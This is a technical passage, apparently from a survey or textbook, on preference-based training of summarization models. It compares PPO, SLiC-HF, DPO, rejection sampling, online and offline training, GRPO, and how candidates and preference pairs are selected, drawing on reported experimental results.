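PPO and SLiC-HF generate a similar number of summaries, about a million for PPO and 800,000 or more for SLiC-HF, but PPO has to generate them in sequential batches. OpenAI's policy generated 512 summaries at a time and was updated on each batch before generating the next, for about 2,000 rounds. SLiC-HF's candidates all come from a fixed fine-tuned model, so many machines can generate and rank them at once. The fine-tuned model also needs to process each post only once for all 8 candidates, which saves more computation as documents get longer.

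OpenAI's reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B policy. SLiC-HF reports no comparable training time, so its efficiency argument is based on counting models and operations. Liu and colleagues used a more demanding procedure, generating 64 candidates per post and comparing each with a baseline summary before choosing 8 to train on. They report that even this preparation took less than 10% of the total training time.

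## Old samples or fresh ones

Developers can take candidates from an existing dataset, from the fine-tuned model, or from the policy as it changes. SLiC-HF got better results from pairs written by its own fine-tuned model than from OpenAI's older comparisons. But a policy soon stops writing like the fine-tuned model it started from, so those pairs go out of date too. Candidates from the current policy show what it gets right and wrong, but they need new rankings.

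### The policy DPO aims at

RLHF trains a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to that problem. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes a summary about 7.4 times as probable, relative to the others, as it was at the start. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates probability on the summaries with the highest reward, and a very large one leaves the starting policy almost unchanged.

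Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible summary. DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two summaries of the same document share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the loss that OpenAI used for its reward model gives the DPO loss:

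$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log h(y_w) - \beta \log h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $h(y)$ is a summary's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred summary $y_w$ about 150 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected summary $y_l$ about 150 times less probable. Their rewards, $\beta \log h$, are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is 0.31. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order influence the next update most.

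The loss doesn't depend on who wrote the pair, but the source can matter because real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible summaries. Old pairs can still work quite well. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarization using OpenAI's comparisons, which they describe as coming from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

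### Statistical rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues, in their follow-up to SLiC-HF, argue that the best pairs for estimating the target policy $\pi^*$ would come from $\pi^*$ itself. That policy doesn't exist before training, but a standard statistical technique can imitate samples from it. The method draws a summary from the fine-tuned model and accepts it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

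where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The fine-tuned model already writes each summary with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and this step multiplies that by a number proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The accepted summaries therefore follow the formula for $\pi^*$, as long as there are enough candidates.

If three summaries have rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5, their chances of acceptance are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. If the fine-tuned model writes them equally often, they make up roughly 70%, 26% and 4% of the accepted summaries. If it writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, the shares are 42%, 46% and 12%, so the second summary is slightly more common than the best one.

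The rewards come from SLiC-HF's ranking model, which compares each candidate with a single baseline summary. A candidate's reward is the log odds that it wins, so rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 correspond to win probabilities of 88%, 82% and 62%. Liu and colleagues choose 8 of 64 candidates for each post, removing accepted ones from the pool and recalculating the highest reward after each round. If the first round accepts only the summary with a reward of 2.0, the summary with a reward of 0.5 has a higher chance of being accepted in the next round, 0.14 instead of 0.05.

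With a very large $\beta$, the method accepts every candidate and becomes ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. With $\beta$ near zero, it keeps only the candidates with the highest rewards, which makes it vulnerable to the ranking model's errors. Liu and colleagues tried four values (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), and 0.5 gave the highest win rate.

AI developers often use "rejection sampling" to mean a simpler method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as scoring a model's outputs with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top ones. Liu and colleagues tested a method of this kind. Its summaries beat the references 53.77% of the time as judged by PaLM 2-L, well below every result in the next table.

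### Three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues trained the same 770-million-parameter model with DPO's loss on pairs from each of three sources. The first three columns of results are win rates against the references, according to the ranking model that labeled the training pairs, a separate reward model and PaLM 2-L. The last two come from people who saw all three summaries of a post, chose the best and rated each from 1 to 5:

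| Source of pairs | Ranking model | Reward model | PaLM 2-L | Chosen by people | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparisons | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% | 21% | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% | 10% | 3.74 |
| Rejection sampling | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% | 48% | 4.02 |

Rejection sampling came first on every measure. The automatic judges ranked the fine-tuned model's samples second, but people ranked them last. The second and third rows could have split the vote if their summaries were similar, but the separate ratings give the same order. A repeat with a different loss gave almost the same result (21%, 11% and 46%). The first row also differs from the others because its labels came from people instead of the ranking model. So for summaries, the human evaluation does not support the idea that a model's own samples are better than old ones simply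 because they are its own.

Selecting good samples seems to matter more. Training on random pairs from all 64 candidates gave a win rate of 68.84%, as judged by PaLM 2-L, hardly better than using 8. The full tournament among the 64 did nearly as well as rejection sampling.

The advantage was also much smaller with a larger summarization model, which had 11 billion parameters. PaLM 2-L's figures for the three sources were then 85.03%, 85.66% and 86.01%.

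### Labeling fresh pairs during training

Rejection sampling still draws all its candidates before training starts. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed dataset with pairs generated and labeled during training. At each step, the current policy writes two summaries of a post, a larger language model chooses the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. This is called online training, whereas offline training uses pairs that people or models wrote and labeled beforehand.

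The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models in the experiment, and the annotator was PaLM 2-L. The annotator judged each pair in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the first or second position. The offline version trained on existing human comparisons. With a different language model, Gemini Pro, as the judge, the offline policy's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept rising.

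Guo and colleagues then picked the best saved version of each policy for a human evaluation, so the late drop doesn't explain the result. On Reddit posts, the online policy won 63.74% of comparisons, lost 7.69% and tied the rest. Online versions of SLiC and of IPO, a method related to DPO that uses a squared loss, won by similar or larger margins. In a four-way test against offline DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, people chose online DPO 58% of the time and none of the others more than 7% of the time. The online policy wrote longer summaries, but people also rated its summaries higher than others of similar length.

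The comparison changes two things at once, because the online pairs had labels from PaLM 2-L and the offline pairs had labels from people. A test with smaller annotators helps to separate them. The table gives online DPO's win rates on Reddit posts, according to Gemini Pro:

| Annotator | Against the fine-tuned model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 50.44% |
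| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 87.46% |

Fresh pairs labeled by either of the smaller annotators did worse than old pairs labeled by humans, so much of online DPO's advantage came from a strong annotator. Human raters saw less of a gap with the smallest annotator, giving online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

If a stronger model is available, it can also write the training examples itself. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined systems that fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's outputs and then used GPT-4 to supply preferences. They attribute virtually all of the second stage's improvement to GPT-4 being stronger than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's outputs, with no preference stage, worked better than the existing two-stage systems. Guo and colleagues don't report a policy fine-tuned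 on PaLM 2-L's summaries, so their experiment can't rule out the same explanation.

### Five explanations for the online advantage

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training based on the same preferences. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, used in place of people, relabeled four existing datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. The researchers trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a smaller proxy model on the labels, then used it to rank fresh pairs. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

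The researchers used the golden model to evaluate the finished policies and compared them at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with one of the clearest gaps on summarization. It did so even though the researchers tried several learning rates and other settings for offline training and only one fixed configuration for online training.

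This result is surprising because the proxy model had no information about preferences beyond the offline dataset. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the advantage of online training was that it covers a wider range of outputs. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run because the updates were the same. Shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the advantage on every dataset except one of chatbot conversations. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs only needed to come from a policy close to the current one.

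To check whether the old outputs were just not good enough, the researchers had the final online policy write both outputs in every pair. Offline training on these much better outputs barely improved on the fine-tuned model.

The proxy model also picked the preferred output more accurately than the offline policy did when used as a classifier. But classification accuracy was a poor guide to output quality. Online policies wrote better outputs than offline policies even though they classified less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies.

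The remaining explanations were the loss function and the size of the policy. Replacing IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better output of each pair still left a gap on most datasets, although the shuffled pairs then worked about as well as fresh ones. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

The probability of the dataset's preferred outputs fell during training, most of all in the offline runs. The loss can still improve when this happens because, like BRIO's contrastive loss, it depends only on differences between outputs' scores. The drop suggests that offline training goes wrong by shifting probability to outputs its dataset doesn't cover, whereas online training soon samples and ranks such outputs.

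Offline training did improve when at least one output in each pair came from the fine-tuned model. Pairing an output from an early online policy with one from a late online policy gave a large difference in quality, but these pairs were less useful because the starting policy was unlikely to generate either output. Rejection sampling is consistent with this finding, since it favors high-reward outputs but chooses only from those the fine-tuned model generated.

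### When old or borrowed samples do better

Later studies found no single best source. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the pairs. On-policy data helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as math, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. The two sources were complementary. Summarization resembles both kinds of task, because readers can check a statement's accuracy against the document, but the document doesn't determine which details they would most want.

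Whether another model's responses help also depends on the starting model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a 7B Mistral model on pairs of its own responses and on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model. The stronger model's responses gave clearly better results on a general test of instruction following. But for Llama and Gemma models that had already had extensive instruction training, another model's responses did worse than their own. A plausible reason is that a weaker model can learn more from responses it would rarely write, while pulling a well-trained model away from its own style is more likely to make it worse.

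*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested different orders of on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds of training. For Zephyr, another 7B model, on-policy pairs worked better than off-policy ones only after a first round of off-policy training. This may be because online preference training can reorder what a model already produces but does little to extend it, a limit described in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). If all of a model's candidates leave out the free bus in the ferry story, ranking them can't teach it to mention the bus.

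Fresh candidates may also bring little that is new, as in BRIO's second round of training.

### Group relative policy optimization

Many developers now use fresh candidate sets through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. In place of PPO's value model, GRPO samples a group of outputs for each input and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. Each output's advantage is

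$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the output's reward, $m$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the four ferry summaries, A to D, have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable. GRPO uses the whole set without dividing it into pairs.

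In the full objective, which *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, each token in output $i$ contributes

$$\min(\rho,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i \ \text{ if } A_i > 0, \qquad \max(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon)\,A_i \ \text{ if } A_i < 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the group. The limits, known as clipping, prevent the objective from increasing further when the ratio moves beyond $1 \pm \epsilon$ in the direction that training favors. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, making a token in a good summary more than 20% more probable than it was under the older policy adds nothing to the objective. Training maximizes the contribution averaged over the tokens in each output and then over the group, minus the usual KL penalty.

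GRPO raised the scores of *DeepSeekMath*'s 7B model by about 4 to 6 points on four math benchmarks. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) credits the method's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It also skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because equal rewards give no reason to prefer one output to another.

Summaries rarely have exactly equal scores, but very small differences cause a related problem. If the four rewards were 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, the advantages would be the same as before, even though the differences might be only noise in the scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward give small advantages. With either version, lowering all four rewards by 0.2 changes none of the advantages, so the least bad summary in a poor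 group still becomes more probable.

### GRPO with summaries

Researchers have to choose what to reward in a summary, because it can't be checked against a correct answer the way a math problem can. Ichihara and colleagues used agreement between candidates, as described above. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combined a score for covering the right topics with one for length. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) compared equally weighted rewards with a method for keeping several qualities in balance. It sampled eight summaries per document from a 7B Qwen model, on news articles and US legislation.

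The choice of reward has a large effect on some scores. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trained models to summarize dialogues. With BERTScore as the only reward, a 3B Qwen model scored 47.21 on ROUGE-1. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised this to 58.00, but BERTScore rose only from 83.10 to 83.22. A 7B model showed the same pattern. Because the large gain was on the measure added to the reward, it is weak evidence that the summaries were better to read.

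GRPO also gives every token in a summary the same advantage. If a mostly excellent summary contains one invented date, training makes the date more probable along with the rest of the summary. *TIAO* (2026) addresses this by changing how much credit each token gets. It also standardizes the score for each quality within the group before combining the scores, so that a quality with a wide numerical range doesn't outweigh the others.

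There is little direct evidence on whether models trained with GRPO summarize better than those trained with DPO. *HAEPO* (2025) includes a small test in which people rated summaries of Reddit posts from two small models. The average ratings were 3.9 and 4.0 with GRPO, and 3.5 and 3.7 with DPO. The standard deviations were as high as 1.2, too large for those differences to mean much.

### Keeping the ranker reliable

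Fresh samples need new rankings, usually in large numbers. Guo and colleagues noticed a change in their policy after about 2,000 steps, which took about 256,000 samples. People can't label that many during training, so a model has to do it, even though PaLM 2-L's choices matched human labels on Reddit summaries only 73% of the time.

A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the proxy model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data. When Guo and colleagues replaced the PaLM 2-L annotator in online DPO with a fixed reward model, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained using the annotator.

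*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where offline training worked better than online training. With a 9B model and an external reward model, offline DPO improved average scores on Danish-language tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed them by at most 0.2 points. The paper attributes this difference to online training repeatedly finding and amplifying the reward model's biases, while offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset. It doesn't test that explanation separately.

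Accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will suit a particular policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models tended to cause over-optimization when they were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own. It also found that a reward model that ranked the policy's outputs correctly still led to slow progress if it gave them nearly equal scores.

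One remedy is to update the reward model during training. Ackermann and colleagues did this for summaries by reweighting old comparisons, but their method requires the probability the original model gave each summary, so it can't easily be applied to summaries whose source is unknown or unavailable. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapted the reward model to the policy's latest outputs, which made training faster in a test of when a model should refuse requests.

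Some rewards stay reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7B Qwen model wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below its true accuracy throughout. The researchers could verify this because they had an answer key. Since summaries don't have one, people would have to judge samples from the policy at intervals throughout training to make a similar check.

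## Which candidates make a useful training set

A language model can write far more candidates than one training step can use, especially when the documents are long. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarize scientific papers and hospital records. Only four candidates per document fit in the memory of their 40-gigabyte GPU, so they built a much larger pool for each document and tested different rules for choosing the four. In some experiments they tried to improve relevance, which they measured by similarity to the reference summary, and in others they tried to improve faithfulness.

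### Long documents from three fields

| | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 41,705 | 115,956 | 119,924 |
| Average document length (tokens) | 8,175 | 5,364 | 3,092 |
| Average reference length (tokens) | 416 | 216 | 205 |

The clinical documents come from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Each one combines the available notes from a patient's stay, and the reference is the part of the discharge summary that describes that stay. Some notes are missing from the database, so references often contain statements that the document doesn't support. The biomedical dataset pairs papers from PubMed, an archive of medical research, with their abstracts. The researchers built the chemical dataset from open-access chemistry papers and their abstracts.

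They fine-tuned two models for long documents, PRIMERA and LongT5, on each dataset, then calibrated PRIMERA because it scored higher. PRIMERA could take in only 4,096 tokens, about half of an average clinical record.

### Two very different pools

For relevance, PRIMERA and LongT5 each generated 10 candidates per document with diverse beam search. The researchers ranked them by a combination of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, measured against the reference. They then trained PRIMERA with BRIO's contrastive loss and the usual maximum likelihood loss.

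The faithfulness pool contained no summaries from either model. Its 66 texts were the reference, five paraphrases of it by GPT-3, and 60 copies of it with errors that the researchers had inserted automatically. Each training set had two good texts (from the reference and its paraphrases) and two corrupted ones. If texts 1 and 2 are good and texts 3 and 4 are corrupted, the loss has terms of the form

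$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_1, h_2)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_1, h_3)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(h_1, h_4)/\tau}}$$

where $h$ is a vector that represents a whole text inside the model, $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between two vectors and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Training moves the good texts' vectors closer together and the corrupted texts' vectors further from them. Unlike BRIO's loss, it doesn't directly compare the probabilities of the texts.

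The results below are changes from the fine-tuned model's scores on the test set, measured in standard deviations of those scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.128 moves a summary from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

### Margin, likelihood and diversity

The researchers tried 14 rules for relevance. This table shows eight of them:

| Rule for choosing four candidates | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
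|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Top beams (most probable) | 0.287 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
| Bottom beams (least probable) | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Widest quality margin | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| Narrowest quality margin | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| Most varied wording | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.114 |
| Least varied wording | 0.275 | −0.049 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
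| Middle of the quality ranking | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

The margin is the average difference in score between neighbors in the ranked set. These differences add up to the gap between the best and worst of the four summaries, so any set that includes the best and worst candidates in the pool has the widest possible margin.

Wide margins worked better than narrow ones on all three datasets, probably because ROUGE and BERTScore are noisy, so a small difference between two candidates may mean nothing. Across all relevance experiments, the correlation between a set's margin and the relevance of the trained model's summaries was 0.48 on clinical records, 0.29 on chemistry papers and 0.38 on biomedical papers. The average quality of the candidates had no consistent effect, with correlations of 0.12, −0.10 and −0.51.

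But choosing the widest margin worked no better on average than choosing at random. Four random candidates out of 20 usually span much of the pool's range. It may be enough to avoid sets in which all the candidates are about equally good.

The evidence for using candidates with varied wording is weaker. Varied wording helped on chemistry papers but made little difference on the other two datasets. Varied sets also tend to have wider margins, since summaries with similar wording get similar scores. In SLiC's test on shorter documents, plain beam search did slightly better than diverse beam search.

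Selecting the top beams gave the best average, but almost all of its lead over random selection comes from the clinical dataset. Random selection was the best of the 14 rules on chemistry papers. Adams and colleagues report one figure per rule and dataset, without error bars, so a difference of 0.018 between two averages is weak evidence that one rule is better.

They also looked at surprise, the disagreement between the model's own ranking of the candidates and the ranking by quality. Relevance training worked best when surprise was low. On the clinical dataset, agreement before training had a correlation of 0.52 with relevance after training, slightly higher than the 0.45 for the candidates' probability. The researchers suggest that when the two rankings differ greatly, training forces large changes in the model's probabilities, which may undo some of what it learned in fine-tuning.

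The researchers don't claim that these correlations are causal. For example, the top beams were also more relevant on average than the other candidates, so their probability might not explain their success.

### Faithfulness training needs plausible errors

Surprising candidates seemed to help with faithfulness. The "hard" rule chose the good texts to which the fine-tuned model assigned the lowest probability and the corrupted texts to which it assigned the highest. It had the highest average gain of the nine rules tested, at 0.179, compared with 0.128 for random selection. The "easy" rule did the opposite and had the lowest, at 0.083. Narrow margins in faithfulness also did better than wide ones (0.149 versus 0.114).

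This makes sense if training works by correcting errors the model might actually make. A model could easily write that the Harwick ferry returns on Monday instead of Friday. It is much less likely to write that the ferry returns on a bus, so learning to reject that sentence changes little.

This result varies by dataset, however. The hard rule did much better than the easy rule on chemistry papers (0.215 against 0.002) and better on biomedical papers (0.147 against 0.071), but the two were nearly equal on clinical records (0.174 and 0.177). It is also unclear why surprise would help faithfulness and harm relevance. The two kinds of training used different losses and different measures of quality, and the experiments can't separate their effects.

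The clinical result may partly reflect poor measurement. One of the three faithfulness metrics, FactScore, uses a model trained to check scientific claims. On clinical records, its average score was 0.52 both for the original references and for every type of corrupted reference. On the other two datasets, it scored the corrupted versions lower than the originals.

### More copying and less relevance

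Relevance training made the summaries more extractive. The researchers measured this with density, which is high when a summary copies long passages from the document. (For each word, take the length of the copied passage it belongs to, or zero if it wasn't copied, then average over the summary.) The table shows averages:

| Density | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 1.97 | 3.53 | 5.87 |
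| Fine-tuned model | 3.1 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| After relevance training | 3.5 | 11.4 | 14.0 |

The fine-tuned model already copied more from the source text than the references did, and training it on candidates that did the same increased the copying. Its summaries therefore became less like the references in this respect, even though the ranking rewarded similarity to them.

More copying also makes automatic faithfulness scores hard to interpret. More extractive summaries scored higher on all three metrics, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.78. Relevance training raised the combined faithfulness score by 0.022 on average, and extra copying could explain a gain that small.

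Faithfulness training usually made summaries less relevant. Eight of the nine rules lowered average relevance, and the mean change was −0.067. The paraphrases may be part of the cause. GPT-3 reworded the references substantially, while the corrupted copies changed only a few words or phrases and so stayed closer to the references by BERTScore. Training therefore favored some paraphrases over corrupted copies that were more similar to the reference.

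Chemists then judged abstracts that three of the models had written for 25 chemistry papers, 75 abstracts in all. (An appendix gives the number of papers as 50.) They marked errors in each abstract and ranked the three for relevance, with 1 as the best:

| Model | Errors per abstract | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Relevance training (random rule) | 3.10 | 1.85 |
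| Faithfulness training (hard rule) | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Faithfulness training removed about two-fifths of the errors, which is the clearest improvement in the study. The differences in relevance rank are small for a sample of this size. The four chemists also co-wrote the paper, although they saw each set of abstracts in random order. Some of the reduction in errors may come from abstracts that contain less information. In the one example the paper prints in full, the faithfulness-trained model's abstract is much shorter than the other two, and the annotator ranked it last for relevance because it described so little of the research.

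To reduce the conflict, the researchers tried a relevance-training rule that chose the four candidates whose rankings by relevance and by faithfulness agreed most closely. It improved both scores on all three datasets, by an average of 0.049 for relevance and 0.151 for faithfulness. The ordinary relevance rules produced average gains of 0.094 and 0.022, so the new rule achieved about half the usual gain in relevance but a much larger gain in faithfulness.

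### Why clinical records gained most

Both kinds of training helped most on clinical records. The average gain in relevance was 0.211, compared with 0.044 for chemistry papers and 0.027 for biomedical papers. For faithfulness, the gains were 0.237, 0.072 and 0.089, in the same order.

Adams and colleagues attribute this to noisy references. Fine-tuning on references with unsupported statements leaves a model with more faults to correct later. The fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 was only 25 on clinical records, against 45 and 48 on the two sets of papers. Candidates largely copied from the document may also dilute the noise, because they contain fewer of the references' unsupported details. That argument doesn't cover faithfulness training, whose good examples were the noisy references and paraphrases of them. The researchers say the reason there is less clear.

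Some of the gain in relevance may also come from longer summaries. The fine-tuned model's clinical summaries averaged 119 tokens, less than a third the length of the references, and choosing the four longest candidates improved relevance more than choosing the four shortest (0.255 against 0.181).

### Quality gap or quality of the better answer

Since 2025, many researchers have also studied which preference pairs make useful training data for DPO. Most train chatbots to follow general instructions and test them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Their results may not fully apply to summaries.

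In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They took answers from seven points in the score distribution (the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean) and trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. For an 8B Llama model, pairing answers two standard deviations above the mean with answers one standard deviation above it gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.63% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the worse answers with ones two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate to 48.18%.

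Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gives the widest gap in scores, but it did about 3 points worse than the best pairing. It also had the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the better answer from as many samples as possible and the worse one from only five.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the better answer matters much more than the gap between the better and worse answers. Improving the better answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the length-corrected win rate on the same benchmark by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the better answers unchanged raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

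Their theory helps to explain this. If $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is how often answer $y$ appears as the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is how often it appears as the rejected one, then minimizing DPO's loss gives the policy

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

provided that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting policy, so that $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. These two terms cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, and the policy learns to write exactly like the preferred answers and no better. If preferred and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 and the policy learns nothing.

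A gap is therefore necessary, but widening it beyond some point adds little. This may reconcile the two studies, since the narrow gap in the 34.63% pairing probably fell short of that point. *AIR* (2025) supports both conclusions, having found moderate gaps useful. It also found that pairs of good answers, such as a 9 and a 7, worked better than pairs of poor answers with the same gap, such as a 3 and a 1.

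Adams and colleagues seem to disagree, because the margin mattered more than average quality in their experiments. But they averaged over all four candidates and didn't test the quality of the best one separately. They also kept training on the reference, which gave the model a good example to imitate regardless of the candidates' quality. In plain DPO, the model has only the preferred answer to imitate.

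### Easy pairs or hard ones

Researchers disagree more sharply about how difficult the training pairs should be. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half. They called a pair difficult if its loss was high, which meant the models ranked its answers wrongly or barely told them apart. Dropping the most difficult half of a large dataset improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset didn't help, so the difficult pairs were not mainly labeling mistakes. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model.

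Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They took a model already trained with DPO, calculated its implicit DPO reward for each answer, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their tests. They argue that DPO learns most from pairs the model can't yet tell apart. A pair with gap $\Delta$ affects the update in proportion to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.5 for a gap of zero and 0.05 for a gap of 3.

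The two measures are closely related, because DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, so a small gap means a high loss. If both studies had measured difficulty with the same model, Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard first. But Gao and colleagues used models they had trained on the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used existing models that were usually different from the one they wanted to train. Neither study tests whether this difference explains the conflict.

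Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a partial answer by combining two gaps. With $r$ as the score from a separate reward model and $\hat r$ as the reward implied by the model being trained, they choose the pairs with the highest values of

$$|r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)| - |\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)|$$

These are pairs of outputs that the reward model scores far apart and the model being trained still scores close together. Without the second pair of absolute value signs, the formula would also favor pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders by wide margins, and those are often errors by the reward model. In one case the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, and the model being trained scored the correct one 5.5 points higher. This pair gets 11.7 without the signs, far above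 average, but only 0.7 with the full formula, which is below average. This fits the findings on relevance from Adams and colleagues, in which wide margins helped and strong disagreement with the model's own ranking did not.

Pairs with small gaps may still be useful for fine-tuning on the better answer alone. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO worked worse as the gap between two answers' ratings shrank. One known problem is that training on such pairs can lower the probability of both answers. The researchers used DPO only on pairs with larger gaps, then fine-tuned the model on just the better answer from each remaining pair. This worked better than ordinary DPO, as one would expect if much of a pair's value lies in its better answer.

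### Pairs that differ in one respect

Two 2026 studies of summarization suggest that the best pairs differ clearly in the quality being trained and little in anything else. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a general measure of this, which compares the difference in reward between two answers with the total difference between them.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained BART with DPO on pairs of its own XSum summaries. Two automatic faithfulness metrics labeled each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the metrics disagreed. A different metric, AlignScore, measured the results:

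| Source of the two summaries | Similarity of wording | AlignScore after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 61.9 |
| Two best beam search outputs | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy decoding | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sampling | 34.9 | 72.0 |

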